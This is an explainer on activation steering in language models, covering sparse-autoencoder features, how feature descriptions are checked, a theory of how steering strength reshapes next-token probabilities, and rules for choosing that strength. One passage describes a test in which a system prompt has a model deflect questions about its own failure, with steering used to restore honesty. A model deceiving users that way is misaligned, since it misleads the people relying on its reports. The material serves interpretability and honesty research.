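# Choosing steering vector magnitude and checking feature explanations in language models

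## Features, steering and descriptions: the background

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations as it runs, without retraining. In the simplest form, a researcher takes a vector that stands for a concept or habit, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or safe coding, multiplies it by a number, and adds the result to the model's activations at one layer. The number must be large enough to change the model's behaviour but not so large that it ruins the text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) observe that researchers have proposed many ways to find the vector but understand much less about how to choose the number.

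Researchers can also insert one of these vectors into a prompt that asks the model what the vector means, and read the answer as a description of it. This is called self-explanation. The result depends on the vector's magnitude, as in steering. One way to choose the magnitude uses two measurements, a cosine similarity and an entropy, but good values on them do not by themselves show that the description is true.

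### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model passes its input tokens through a stack of layers to compute output probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this stack through the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from this position and earlier ones, and a feedforward block processes the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output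 to the stream rather than overwriting it, so after the last layer the stream is the sum of the embedding and every block's output. In steering, a researcher adds another vector to this sum, and later layers process it together with the rest.

Each block normalises the stream before reading it. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, doubling the vector's length leaves the block's input practically unchanged. The block responds to the stream's direction, so the effect of an added vector depends on how far it turns the stream, and the same vector turns a longer stream less. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*,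 measured average stream lengths of about 1,577 in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each at the layer they steered. Adding a vector of length 10 can noticeably turn the stream in the Llama model but barely turns it in the Qwen model.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

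Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The likely token contributes 0.7 × 0.36 ≈ 0.25 and each of the others 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.23, for a total of about 0.94 nats. Four equal chances give ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the most that four options allow, and complete certainty gives 0. Entropy is blind to which token holds the 0.7. A model that is confidently wrong has the same entropy as one that is confidently right.

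### Splitting an activation into features

A stream vector at some layer (an activation) is hard to interpret number by number. Two hypotheses guide most attempts to decompose it. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

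If both hold, then an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns the stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Their SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes how active each feature i is:

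fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned encoder vector, cᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a learned constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, its feature direction. Training penalises the SAE for the gap between x and x̂ and also for total feature activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given token. The largest SAE in that work had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder, as much as a third, belongs to no feature at all.

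Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which determines what it adds. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare the encoder to a detector and the decoder to a generator. They use the decoder vectors as the features' representations because a good detector has to account for whatever else overlaps with its signal, so its weights may not represent the concept cleanly. Training does not force the two vectors to agree. It also does not test how adding dᵢ by hand changes the model's text, since the objective is only to reconstruct activations.

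Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a feature in Gemma 2 that activates strongly on the word "primary". Steering with it at low or medium strength did not produce text about primary things. At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Arad and colleagues call this an input feature, meaning one that responds to something in the text so far. Output features push the model towards particular words. They found that few features do both well, and that input features are more common in the early layers and output features in the late ones.

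### Adding, clamping and replacing

The basic steering operation, in the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, is

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale each feature direction to length 1 and add it at every token position, in the prompt as well as in the text the model is generating.

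To say how far this turns the stream, researchers use cosine similarity, which compares two vectors by direction alone:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine similarity to v = (1, 0) is 3/5 = 0.6, and doubling h would not change this. Adding v to h with α = 5 gives (8, 4), whose similarity to v is about 0.89. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen at their strongest negative setting, the stream grew to about one and a half times its original length, and its cosine similarity to the unsteered stream was 0.64.

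The measure also compares features with each other, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean that two features have different effects. In the same study, three of the Qwen features, labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, had pairwise similarities of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. Although they were geometrically close to unrelated, each seemed to steer the model toward much the same content.

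Clamping sets a feature's activity to a fixed value k, whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the version they take from Templeton and colleagues. They encode the activation, note the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, set the one feature to k, decode, and put the unreconstructed part back. Everything except the edited feature cancels, so the result is

x + (k − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that varies from token to token. It adds k times the feature direction where the feature is inactive and nothing where its activity is already k, whereas plain addition adds the same vector at every token. Arad and colleagues use a procedure between the two. They raise the feature's activity by a multiple of the strongest feature activity found in the prompt, then pass on the decoder's output without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error.

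These choices make reported strengths hard to compare. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its own highest observed activity, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. In Arad and colleagues' work, a factor of 10 means 10 times the activity of whichever feature is most active in the prompt. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's work, a coefficient of 1,000 is a length in the residual stream.

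Replacement discards the original activation and puts a multiple of v in its place. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) mention its use in self-explanation, where a feature is inserted at the position of a placeholder token in a prompt about that token's meaning. The multiplier is then the insertion scale. The scale matters even though the next block normalises the vector before reading it, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised vector. If the inserted vector is short, the first few additions outweigh it. If it is very long, they barely change its direction, and it passes through the later layers almost unchanged.

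### Vectors from contrasting prompts

The difference-of-means method computes a steering vector without an SAE, using two sets of prompts, one that shows the target concept and one that does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use code safety as an example. They run safe and malicious prompts through the model, record the activation at the chosen layer for each, and average within each set to get μ₊ (safe) and μ₋ (malicious). The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋. This gives α a natural unit, because α = 1 is exactly the step from the average malicious activation to the average safe one.

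The second set can contain prompts that express the opposite concept or arbitrary prompts that lack the concept, and the two choices produce different vectors. The vector v reflects any systematic difference between the sets, so if the safe prompts were also longer or more polite, v would partly represent length or politeness too.

There are millions of SAE features, and they come without names, unlike a difference-of-means vector, which is named for a concept someone chose beforehand.

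### How features get their descriptions

Auto-interp uses another language model to describe features. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues first runs the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it then selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, marks the tokens the feature fired on, lists how strongly it fired, and asks an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short interpretation. The explainer described one feature, which fired on "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", as responding to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A second model then uses the description to predict which new excerpts activate the feature, and the description is scored by how well those predictions match the feature's activity. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of interpreting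 a million features at $200.

A feature's description depends on which text excerpts it is based on. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, they got concise, specific descriptions that often missed the rest of the feature's range. Sampling evenly across all activation levels could produce descriptions too broad to mean much.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature for relevance to the bridge. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that by the same grading the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, so the name fits only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had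 already argued that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. That is a fair defence of the name as a guide to steering at high values, but a weaker defence of it as a description of what the feature responds to in ordinary text.

Some features are very hard to describe from the texts on which they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts on which it fires have no simple common theme, except that such a word is likely to come next.

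### Two meanings of "faithful"

A description of a feature can be correct on the input side, by predicting when the feature fires, or on the output side, by predicting what the feature does to the model's text. Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence. Their code-error feature fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it also fired on division by zero. They took this as evidence only for the input side. To test the output side, they clamped the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, and the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model predicted the result that bug-free code would have given. The input-side evidence was also incomplete, because they found it harder to measure whether a feature fires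 whenever its concept is present than whether the concept is present whenever the feature fires.

A feature's effect when steered can also disagree with the label based on its top-activating texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of such texts. Unsteered, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they added the feature with a coefficient of 500, the model tended to drop the disclaimer and talk like a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 it gave no disclaimers. Only a minority of the samples at 500 were fully coherent, so the Qwen result is somewhat unclear. Steering a similar Gemma feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" in text that passed all their coherence checks.

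Researchers often have to use the same steering run to judge both whether the strength is well chosen and whether the description is faithful in either sense, although these are separate questions. Arad and colleagues show how the strength can affect the second judgment with a feature for hair. At low strength, the model's sentence about a woman in the distance didn't change. At a middle strength, it became a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it became the word "hair" repeated to the end. The description is right throughout, but the low- and high-strength runs would have made it look useless. With the "primary" feature, no strength they show produces the expected text, and a researcher who tried only one could not tell whether the setting was bad or the description held only on the input side. Fluent text at a moderate strength doesn't show that a description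 is faithful either, since Gemma's "we" was fluent and the label still failed to predict it.

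## How steering strength changes what a model writes

As the strength of the hair feature rose, the model's sentence was at first unchanged, then fluent and about hair, and finally one repeated word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a mathematical account of this kind of pattern. They derive it for difference-of-means vectors in a model much simpler than a transformer, then check how much of it holds in real transformers.

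### A simplified model

In the simplified model, the vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping groups of equal size, and each group is one concept. The running example has nine tokens in three concepts: lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, though the next token may come from another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, since real text mixes concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

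The first of the theory's two assumptions is that the probability of the next token depends only on which concept the context belongs to. Token z has probability a_z after any context from its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after any other context. The letter "b" is therefore more likely after "aab" than after "ABB", and equally likely after every uppercase context.

The model has no layers, attention or normalisation. It stores a freely trainable vector h for each context in the training data and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. The second assumption is that training succeeds perfectly, so that the softmax of these logits matches the probabilities in the data. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained such a model on a small artificial dataset, its loss reached 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317, so the assumption is safe for the toy model. It is an idealisation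 for large language models, but the researchers defend it by noting that these models memorise much of their training data.

Steering adds αv to the model's hidden state h, where α is the steering strength and v is the mean hidden state over contexts that express the target concept minus the mean over contexts that do not.

### How steering reweights the next token

The logits are linear in h, so adding αv to h adds α times Wv to the logits. Wv is the average of the logits over the positive contexts minus their average over the negative ones. In a perfectly trained model, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens in that context share, and the softmax ignores shared constants. Steering therefore raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), where

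M(z) = [average of ln p(z | c) over positive contexts c] − [average of ln p(z | c) over negative contexts c]

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of the token. It measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the token is in the positive contexts than in the negative ones. Under the first assumption, M(z) is positive for every token of the target concept, where it equals ln(a_z / b_z), and zero or negative for every other token.

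The softmax exponentiates the raised logit, and exp(ln p(z) + αM(z)) is p(z) · exp(αM(z)). Dividing by the total gives the steered probability:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Steering multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with α, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Suppose a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 after a prompt, and their log-odds are 2, 1 and 0. The first two tokens belong to the target concept and the third does not. At α = 1, steering multiplies the first probability by e² ≈ 7.39, the second by e ≈ 2.72 and the third by 1. The products are 0.37, 0.41 and 0.80. Dividing each by their sum, 1.58, gives the second row of this table.

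| α | First token (M = 2) | Middle token (M = 1) | Third token (M = 0) | Target concept (first + middle) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 |

The middle token rises and then falls, even though it belongs to the concept that the vector promotes. At first it takes probability from the third token. Later it loses more to the first token than it gains. The derivative of the steered probability shows when the change comes:

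dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average here weights each token's M by its steered probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average passes it. The average always rises with α, because its derivative with respect to α is the variance of M. In the example, the average reaches the middle token's M of 1 when the first and third tokens are equally likely, which happens when 0.05 · exp(2α) = 0.80, or α = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The middle token's probability peaks there at 0.27.

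The theorem generalises this. As α increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that the probabilities of tokens with the highest M in the vocabulary always rise and those of tokens with the lowest M always fall. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M, so they peak at smaller α than target tokens. Over a range of α, target tokens therefore become more likely while other tokens become less likely. At larger α, a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

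The peak's position depends on the prompt as well as the vector. If another prompt gave the same three tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.15 and 0.84, the middle token would peak at α ≈ 2.2 instead of 1.39. A strength tuned on one prompt can therefore be too weak or too strong on another, even with the same vector.

The entropy of the example's distribution also rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. It is 0.61 nats without steering, about 1.09 at α = 1.5 and 0.24 at α = 4, so entropy can be low with either very weak or very strong steering.

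### The concept as a whole, and the cost

Although individual target tokens can rise and fall, the probability of the target concept as a whole only rises. Write P(α) for the summed steered probability of its tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that

ln [P(α) / (1 − P(α))] = r + ν(α)

where r is the value without steering and ν(α) accumulates, from 0 to α, the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. For the target concept this gap is always positive. Solving for P gives a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs, and levels off near 1. In the example, P is 0.07 at α = −1, 0.20 at 0, 0.83 at 2 and 0.99 at 4.

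Any rising curve between 0 and 1 can be written as a sigmoid of some function, so the formula alone barely constrains the shape. The tighter constraint comes from the slope of ν, which for the target concept is at least the lowest M among its tokens and at most the full spread of M across the vocabulary. In the example, the slope always lies between 1 and 2. The curve can stretch or bend within these limits, but it never falls.

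How steering changes the probability of a concept other than the target depends on the M values of its tokens. If they all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, the concept's probability falls steadily as α rises. If the concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α. (The paper's text describes the probability as returning to its unsteered value, but the formula gives zero.) In earlier theoretical work, Park and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of off-target concepts stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference partly to modelling assumptions and partly to measurement, since a concept's tokens can change in probability and still be too unlikely to appear in sampled text.

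To measure the cost of steering, they use cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. For small α the increase is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

with the variance of M taken under the unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum, and any small step away from a minimum costs something. Doubling a small α roughly quadruples the cost. In the example the variance is 0.2875, so the formula gives about 0.036 at α = 0.5, where the exact increase is 0.043. By α = 2 the formula gives 0.58 and the exact increase is 1.03, so the quadratic rule is only local.

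The rule is also symmetrical, and the exact cost is not: it is 0.21 at α = 1 and 0.10 at α = −1.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true for their measure of performance, which is how well the model predicts ordinary text. But a model steered toward joy should predict ordinary text somewhat worse, because ordinary text is not especially joyful. Cross-entropy doesn't separate that intended change from damage to grammar or sense.

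### Very large strengths in a transformer

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which matters most when α is large. In a transformer, αv is still part of the residual stream after the last layer, so the final logits are

LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation before the unembedding, W is now the unembedding matrix, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later blocks add. Each of those blocks reads a normalised stream, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound. As α grows, it swamps both h and R(α), and normalising the sum gives almost the same result as normalising v alone. The logits approach LN(v) Wᵀ, or LN(−v) Wᵀ for large negative α.

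The prompt entered only through h and R(α), so it no longer has any influence. The model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote, which can lead to the kind of repetition seen with the hair feature. Because a transformer settles on one fixed distribution, its cross-entropy levels off. In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps growing with α because the model puts ever more probability on the tokens with the highest M.

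### Checks on eleven models

The experiments cover 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The 12 concepts include traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy and topics such as mathematics and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that express it. In the main experiments, the contrasting set was 500 texts that the steered model produced from an empty prompt. The researchers steered a middle layer in these experiments.

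To test the single-peak prediction, researchers took the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 and traced their probabilities back to α = 0. As α increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "destruction" and "murderous" for evil, but fewer were related to it when the researchers steered early layers. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will become the most likely at large α. This generally held only when steering the last layer, where little remains between the vector and the logits. At intermediate layers, probabilities still rise and fall, but researchers can't use the measured M to predict which tokens will become the most likely.

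For concept probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each completion expressed the concept. Many of the curves were S-shaped, and in the appendix they describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and a difficult concept such as lying gave messier curves than joy. In some cases punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of α, so the concept disappeared from the text at those strengths.

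Another failure came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. The early rise came largely from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the early rise. The shape of the curve can therefore depend on the judge's prompt as well as on the steered model.

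Cross-entropy gave the cleanest results. For every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened at large α in both directions. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

It is less settled whether cross-entropy tracks the quality of a steered model's writing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, under uniform steering of the larger Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy rose and a judge's coherence ratings fell at higher coefficients. But *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses of knowledge or fluency did not predict the loss of coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Coherence also broke down earlier and more steeply when steering pushed the models towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour. An effect that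 depends on the direction is compatible with the theory away from zero, as the 0.21 and 0.10 in the example show, but a test of general ability could miss the breakdown in coherence.

### How often steering succeeds

The judge in these experiments accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. By that standard a page of "happiness happiness happiness" is a full success for joy, so concept probability can stay high long after the text has stopped being useful. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used a stricter standard. They sorted steered responses into three classes:

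- under-steered, when the response makes sense but lacks the concept;
- successful, when it contains the concept and still answers the prompt coherently;
- over-steered, when it no longer answers the prompt coherently.

Their dataset covers every combination of 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B) and two kinds of vector. They tried the difference-of-means vector at 45 strengths and the probe vector at 18. The probe vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. GPT-5-nano labelled the resulting responses, about 1.42 million in total. Three people checked a sample of 600, and their chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.83 (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement). The analysis leaves out pairs of prompt and concept where the unsteered response already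 showed the concept, because its presence could not be attributed to steering.

As α increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common. Success rose and then fell, in an inverted U. This is compatible with the S-curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, because the two studies use different measures. The share of texts that contain the concept can keep rising while the share that both contain it and make sense falls.

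Success was still uncommon. The overall rate ran from 10.7% for probe vectors on Qwen to 23.2% for probe vectors on Gemma, with difference-of-means vectors between 16.1% and 22.2%. These averages depend on the strengths tried, and a grid wide enough to show both failures will include many bad settings, but Fan and colleagues found that the rate stayed low throughout the range of α. Concepts about surface form, such as emojis or uppercase text, did worst. With difference-of-means vectors on Gemma, they succeeded 12.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for matters of discourse such as tone or warnings and 27.0% for personas and topics. Some surface-form concepts, such as "exactly 3 bullet points", are hard to steer because they require the model to count, and adding a constant vector is poorly suited to that.

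The workable range of α varied widely between conditions. On Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors needed values about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors for comparable effects. On Llama, probe vectors worked at values more than 20 times smaller than on the other two models. Differences in scale may explain much of this. A difference-of-means vector inherits the scale of the activations it came from, but a probe vector is made of classifier weights, whose length isn't tied to that scale. Residual stream vectors are also far longer in some models than in others. Scale can't explain all of the variation, because even with the same model and method, some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow band of α, while others had a wide range that worked. The workable range also varied between prompts, but less.

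All three of these models are small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows a steep decline in coherence in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, steered at its first 16 layers with difference-of-means vectors. All 313 responses passed a coherence threshold at α = 1, but only 63 did at α = 3 and only 4 at α = 5.

### A replication on Llama 3.1

The theory and the large dataset both concern vectors made from contrasting examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) looks at SAE features instead. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs to repeat the main steps of Templeton and colleagues' work. The paper presents selected examples rather than a survey, so its results show that certain failures happen but not how often. Its steering coefficient is also a different quantity from α. The method multiplies the feature's existing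 output by the coefficient and adds the result to that output, so a coefficient of 0 changes nothing and 2 triples the feature's contribution.

Ronge and colleagues replicated the basic effect of steering. When they steered with a feature labelled as mentions of coffee, at a coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other features needed much larger coefficients, such as 10 for a feature about regret and sadness and 15 for one about conditional phrases like "would have".

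Small changes in the coefficient could have odd effects. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it wrote soccer and went on to mention basketball. It wrote tennis only at a coefficient of 2. Ronge and colleagues regard the switch to soccer as unexplained. The reweighting formula suggests one explanation, if it carries over to SAE features. Soccer may be like the middle token in the example, which starts out likelier than tennis and which the vector boosts more than baseball but less than tennis. Soccer would then be the most likely of the three at intermediate coefficients, and tennis at higher ones. Nobody has measured the probabilities that would confirm this.

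A second case fits the formula less easily. When a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health was steered at a coefficient of 5, the model named coffee. At 6 and 8 it named hot tea first and coffee only afterwards, and at 8 its syntax also began to break down. The formula would produce this order only if the feature favoured tea over coffee, which would make the label wrong. Ronge and colleagues interpret the switch to tea as a first sign of the model's output breaking down.

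Steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers had little influence. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were all labelled "references to coffee" but steered the model differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it with a coefficient of −20 and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

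The effect of steering with a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences depended on context. A coefficient of −10 reduced talk of protection in a passage about chemical experiments, as the label would suggest. The same coefficient also removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras, even though that passage didn't involve danger.

Ronge and colleagues also question a common way of finding a safe range of coefficients. In an earlier test of 29 features, Anthropic researchers found that coefficients between −5 and 5 left a model's MMLU scores largely intact. That result shows that the model still works, but a feature with no effect would pass the same test. In one example, steering with a feature labelled as pigeons and airborne topics left the model's answers coherent but did not make it mention pigeons. When asked for an example of a bird, the unsteered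 model wrote "hummingbird". With the feature at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10, it wrote "American robin" every time, followed by correct facts about robins.

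## Rules for setting the strength

Steering with the pigeon feature left the model's answers coherent but didn't make them mention pigeons, so a researcher choosing a strength has to measure both the intended effect and any loss of coherence. The simplest rules only put strengths on a comparable scale, while more elaborate ones compute a new strength for every token.

### Strength relative to the residual stream

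One rule expresses the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of the stream it joins:

relative strength = |α| ‖v‖ / mean ‖h‖

A researcher runs the model on some prompts, measures the stream's average length at the layer to be steered, and solves for the α that makes the added vector a chosen fraction of that length. If v is at right angles to h, this fraction, the relative strength, also determines how far the stream turns. A relative strength of 0.3 turns it by about 17 degrees, and 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

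Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scaled their coefficients to the stream's mean length. They steered Qwen at up to ±1,000, which is 0.63 of its mean length of about 1,577. The limit was ±400 for Gemma, or 0.52 of about 772, and ±10 for Llama, or 0.29 of about 35. A raw coefficient of 400 would be a quarter of the stream's mean length in Qwen and more than eleven times the mean length in Llama. When they steered with several features at once, the length of the summed vector mattered. Three of their Qwen directions, each of length 1, add up to a vector of length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 on all three adds a vector of length 955.

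The mean length of the stream can be a poor guide to its length at individual tokens. In Qwen, the mean is 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the generated text. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to a stream of length 1,577 should make it 1.18 times as long, but the measured ratio was 1.57. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to the shorter vectors in the generated text, but that can't be the full explanation because they measured the ratio over prompt positions. A few very long vectors in the prompt could also pull the mean above the typical length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that the first prompt token in Llama and Qwen models has its own distribution of lengths, and that lengths in Gemma varied widely at most layers.

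Even with the right lengths, equal relative strengths can have different effects. The next table uses Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measure of lexical diversity. They divide the number of distinct words in a text by the total number of words, then divide that ratio by the ratio for unsteered text on the same prompts. A value of 1 means steering did not change diversity.

| Model and feature | Coefficient | Relative strength | Lexical diversity |
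|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AI disclaimer | +500 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, AI disclaimer | −500 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, AI disclaimer | +200 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, AI disclaimer | −200 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Llama, AI capabilities | +10 | 0.29 | 1.08 |

The prompts differ between models, but the two Qwen rows use the same model, feature and prompts, and differ only in sign. The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction as well as its length, and feature directions can do damage that random directions of the same length don't. Relative strength therefore gives a sensible range to search, but isn't enough to choose a value within it.

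### Sweeping within a quality budget

Researchers usually search that range by generating text at many strengths, discarding those at which quality falls below a threshold, and picking the remaining strength that produces the most of the target concept. Suppose strengths of 1, 2 and 3 give concept scores of 40, 70 and 90 and coherence scores of 94, 88 and 60. With a coherence threshold of 85, researchers would discard 3 and pick 2.

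*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses this rule with a budget of 90%, so coherence must stay at or above 90% of its level in the unsteered model under a well-behaved system prompt. The search covers the layer, the coefficient and whether to steer every token or only the response. In one test, a system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to deflect questions about a failure it had committed, and steering was meant to restore honesty. A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. At their best settings, three steering methods scored about 62 to 77 for honesty and about 87 to 89 for coherence.

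In 2024, Anthropic researchers had already reported a steering "sweet spot", a middle range of strengths outside which the model's capabilities degraded. Ronge and colleagues later questioned the safe range from this test of 29 features. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the study also reported off-target effects and a mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and what steering with it does. The single-peak theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason to expect a sweet spot.

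A quality budget limits damage only to the qualities it measures. In the honesty and compassion tests, the researchers used the coherence rule to choose settings for plain fixed-coefficient steering, but those settings still lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks (MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval). In five-turn conversations about honesty, coherence scores stayed close to those of the honest baseline, yet fixed-coefficient steering produced the most repetition of whole sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. Small changes to the selected layer or coefficient also made performance drop sharply.

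### Calibrating the effect on the logits

Vectors can also be put on a common scale through their effect on the output. The researcher sets a target τ for the largest change in any token's logit, then scales each vector until it reaches that target. If the vector joins the stream just before the unembedding matrix W, with no normalisation in between, the logit of token y changes by α(v · W_y), where W_y is the row of W for that token. The strength is then

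α = τ / max |v · W_y|

with the maximum taken over the vocabulary. Suppose one vector changes its most affected token's logit by 0.5 per unit of strength and another does so by 0.02. With τ = 3, the first needs a strength of 6 and the second a strength of 150.

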